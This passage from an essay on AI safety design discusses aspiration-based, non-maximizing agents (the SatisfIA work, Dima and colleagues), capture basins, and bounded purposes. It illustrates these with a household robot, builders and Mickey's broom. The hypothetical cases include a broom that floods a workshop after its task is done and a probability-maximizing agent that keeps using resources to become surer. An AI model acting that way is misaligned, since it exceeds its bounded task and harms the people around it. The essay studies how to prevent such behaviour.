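Jobst Heitzig, whose classes of shelters, glades and lakes were described earlier, also works on AI agents that do not maximize anything. *Aspiration-based designs 1: Informal introduction*, from the SatisfIA project, expresses doubt that anyone can write down an objective function that a very capable AI could safely maximize. The project therefore gives its agents *aspirations*, which are constraints on the state of the world, on its course over time or on the probabilities of different courses.

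One example of an aspiration is that a spaceship's expected position in a week should be a certain point between the Earth and the Sun, with a standard deviation of at most 100 km and a speed relative to that point of at most 1 km/h. This sets a target with tolerances and a deadline but no limits along the way, although the definition allows them.

The basic algorithm handles a simpler kind of goal. In *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a household robot shops for apples, and the aspiration is an expected number of apples. The robot can stay at home, walk to the market, which always works, or take a bus, which arrives in time with probability 2/3. At the market, it can buy three or six apples.

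Suppose a robot's aspiration is three apples. It can buy three, or it can toss a coin to decide whether to get six or none, since the average is the same. The post rejects the second method as catastrophic in general. For example, an agent that had to restore the pre-industrial climate, as measured by global mean temperature, might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

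The algorithm it proposes instead avoids extreme actions where possible, but it may still choose the bus. If it does, the robot aims for an average of 4.5 apples when it reaches the market, and comes home with none a third of the time. If the household needs at least three apples today, an expected total is the wrong kind of target. If C is the set of states in which the robot is at home with at least three apples, only walking is certain to reach C.

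The same framework can express this purpose if we count successful runs instead of apples. The post notes that if every acceptable final state adds 1 to the total and every other final state adds 0, the expected total is the probability of ending in an acceptable state. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The agent can then aim to make each desired event happen with probability at least α and each undesired event with probability at most β.

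A bounded purpose under uncertainty fits this form. The desired event is reaching C, the undesired event is leaving K first, and an episode ends when either happens or time runs out. This application is an inference, but it is close to what Dima and colleagues describe.

Their algorithm also resembles steering within a capture basin. For each state, it computes the *feasibility set*, all the expected totals that some policy can still achieve. After each step, it adjusts the aspiration to keep it feasible, much as a controller makes only moves that keep the system in the basin. But the robot in the corridor could stay in its basin forever without reaching cell 4. Dima and colleagues exclude such endless delays by assuming that the agent can never return to a state it has left. Since there are finitely many states, every episode ends.

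### What a system could do and what it does

Flint's definition concerns what a system tends to do, while a capture basin contains every state from which the system could reach the target within its limits. The start of the building job is in the basin even if the builders plan to do no work all month. A critic can fairly say that finishing the job isn't the builders' purpose if they never work towards it.

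We can describe a tendency by fixing the feedback rule. If the builders always put up five panels a day until they finish, they succeed from every state in the capture basin. If they work only every second day, they would need until the 39th day to finish from an empty site, and their food runs out before then. We can instead require every permitted evolution to reach the target, but this is usually too strict. If the builders are free to do nothing, the absorption basin contains only sites where the house is already finished.

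As the objection says, the capture basin alone does not describe a tendency. But once we know the rule a system follows, the basin lets us tell whether the system fails because of that rule or because no rule could succeed from the same start. The builders who rest every second day fail because of how they work, since other builders could have finished from the same start. After the fire, no builders could have finished. Flint's definition puts both sites outside the basin of attraction, so it does not distinguish between them.

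### Whose target is it?

Every pair of sets K and C, with C inside K, has a capture basin. The builders' site has one for the target "100 panels in place" and another for "37 panels in place and the rest in a heap". We cannot tell from the mathematics which target the builders are pursuing.

Other accounts of goals face the same problem. *Defining optimization* notes that one could call whatever a system ends up doing its target, just as any series of choices maximizes some utility function. The *Informal introduction* on aspiration-based designs deals with this by counting an agent as a maximizer only if its decision algorithm takes an objective function and searches for the action that maximizes it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues likewise separate goals from mere specifications of behaviour. They treat a goal as a mental attitude that the agent has chosen to put effort into fulfilling.

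We can compare the predictions of different hypotheses without looking inside the system. If the builders' target is a finished house, they should replace any missing panel and stop at 100. If they also accept a limit, such as not using panels from the neighbour's shed, they should respect it even when it slows the job. Flint's *retargetability* is another kind of evidence. If changing a few memory cells makes a robot carry a vase to a different place, those cells probably store its target.

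Such tests can rule out some pairs K and C, but they can never narrow the choice to one. Builders who have never run short of panels behave the same way whether or not they would raid the shed in a shortage. Capture basins therefore fail as a method for discovering purposes. They are useful when someone, such as an engineer or a manager, has already stated a purpose, or when other evidence suggests one.

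### Limits that nobody wrote down

K can exclude only states that the model distinguishes. If Mickey's model includes the water in the cauldron but not the water on the floor, K cannot exclude a flood, and a broom that floods the workshop may still reach the target without leaving K.

Adding the floor to the state solves this case but not the general problem, because the state will always leave something else out. The aspiration-based approach partly addresses this. An agent with a bounded target can usually reach it in many ways, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to prefer actions that seem safe by general criteria unrelated to the task.

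One criterion is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar work. Another is the *disordering potential* of a state, which is the highest entropy that any policy could give to the future from there. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it failed or tried to cause disorder. In a deterministic world where different choices lead to different histories, it is the logarithm of the number of histories still possible. An agent that prefers a low value avoids positions from which it could do many things, including harmful ones.

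Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing these measures outright, because that would bring back the problems of optimization. They suggest choosing at random among suitable actions, giving higher probabilities to those that score as safer. A random choice is unlikely to pick an action that is harmful in some special way.

These criteria are heuristics and do not guarantee that the floor stays dry. A default policy learned from people filling cauldrons would probably help, because people usually stop when the cauldron is full. But if every way of filling the cauldron floods the floor, choosing among them cannot prevent the flood. The objection therefore stands, though it applies to any goal anyone writes down. A reward function that omits the floor has the same gap and also drives the agent towards extremes.

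### After the cauldron is full

Mickey's broom fills the cauldron while the floor is still dry, so its run reaches the target and counts as a success in the sense of Capt(K, C). The flood comes later, when the definition no longer applies. The capture basin therefore defines when the job is complete but doesn't require the broom to stop then.

An agent's programmer has to settle this explicitly. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define two versions of an achievement goal. In one, the agent drops the goal and its plan as soon as it believes it has succeeded. In the other, it finishes its current plan first. If the broom's plan is to carry 100 buckets and the cauldron holds ten, the broom stops after ten buckets under the first version and pours another 90 onto the floor under the second. In the SatisfIA framework, the agent becomes inactive when the episode ends and waits for a new task.

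Stopping once the target is reached is not always safe. A builder who stops work as soon as the last panel is in place may leave a saw running. We can require a safe ending by shrinking the target to C ∩ Viab(K), as we did for the robot that had to survive its visit to cell 4, or by adding a second stage, such as keeping the meeting in the diary until it takes place. Both remedies use capture basins, but someone has to notice that what happens after reaching the target matters.

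This is a weakness if we want K and C to describe everything we care about. But it is also an advantage for a bounded purpose, because a purpose that constrained the whole future could never end.

### Pushes along the way

Unlike Flint's definition, the definition of Capt(K, C) does not include perturbations. A state is in the basin if at least one path from it succeeds, even if the slightest perturbation would make that path fail.

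If a feedback rule succeeds from every state in a set, a single push that keeps the system inside the set does not prevent success. The distance to the edge of the set shows how large a push the system can absorb. At the start, the building site can lose up to 20 panels. If someone takes panels down during the work and returns them undamaged to the store, the builders can reinstall up to 50, because they have ten spare days.

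Repeated pushes can do more harm than their size suggests. If someone takes down two panels every night and puts them back in the store, the site gains only three panels from one evening to the next. The builders then need 33 days and run out of food before they finish, although each night undoes less than half a day's work. If they lose only one panel a night, they finish in 25 days. The game version of the basin guarantees success even if up to two panels are removed each night, but it requires food for 33 days instead of 20 when the site is empty.

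Disturbances that damage whatever does the optimizing are harder to include, but Flint allows for them by insisting on analysing the whole physical system. We can include some of this damage by adding the number of healthy builders to the state. The basin then shows how many of them could fall ill with the target still reachable. But if a fault in the robot's memory makes it carry the ball uphill, the fault changes the rule that selects the controls. A capture basin treats the controls as free choices, so it still includes states from which the faulty robot will certainly fail. Flint's closed system is the better model for robustness to this kind of fault.

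### How sure is sure enough?

Under uncertainty, maximizing the probability of capture brings back the open-ended effort that a bounded target was supposed to remove. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, discusses this problem using the modest-sounding task of filling Mickey's cauldron. Even if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, a broom that maximizes this probability always has a reason to use spare resources to become a little surer.

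A threshold removes the reason to keep inspecting. Suppose the broom is 90% sure and each inspection reduces the remaining doubt to a tenth. With a threshold of 99.9%, it can stop after two inspections. If it maximizes the probability instead, no number of inspections is enough. *Task AGI* describes tasks as things that an AI can accomplish and be done with, and a broom with a threshold comes closer to having such a task.

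But a threshold does not forbid further effort. *Aspiration-based designs 2* makes this criticism of satisficing in general, since an agent that needs a total of at least E could still maximize it. The basic agents it proposes aim for exactly E instead. An exact target would make little sense for a probability of success, because a broom that had to succeed in exactly 99.9% of cases might have to spoil some of its successes. It is more sensible to set no upper limit on the probability and limit the effort itself, for instance by including the number of trips to the well in the state and allowing at most 20 in K. Even a broom that maximized its probability of success would then have to stop after 20 trips.

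The threshold must also be achievable. If the highest possible probability is 0.95, a broom that needs 0.999 can never meet its threshold, like the learner whose aspiration level is too high. When the threshold is unreachable, the minimum-cost controller of Pan and colleagues goes back to maximizing the probability of success. A bounded purpose needs a different fallback, such as lowering the threshold once or giving up and telling someone.
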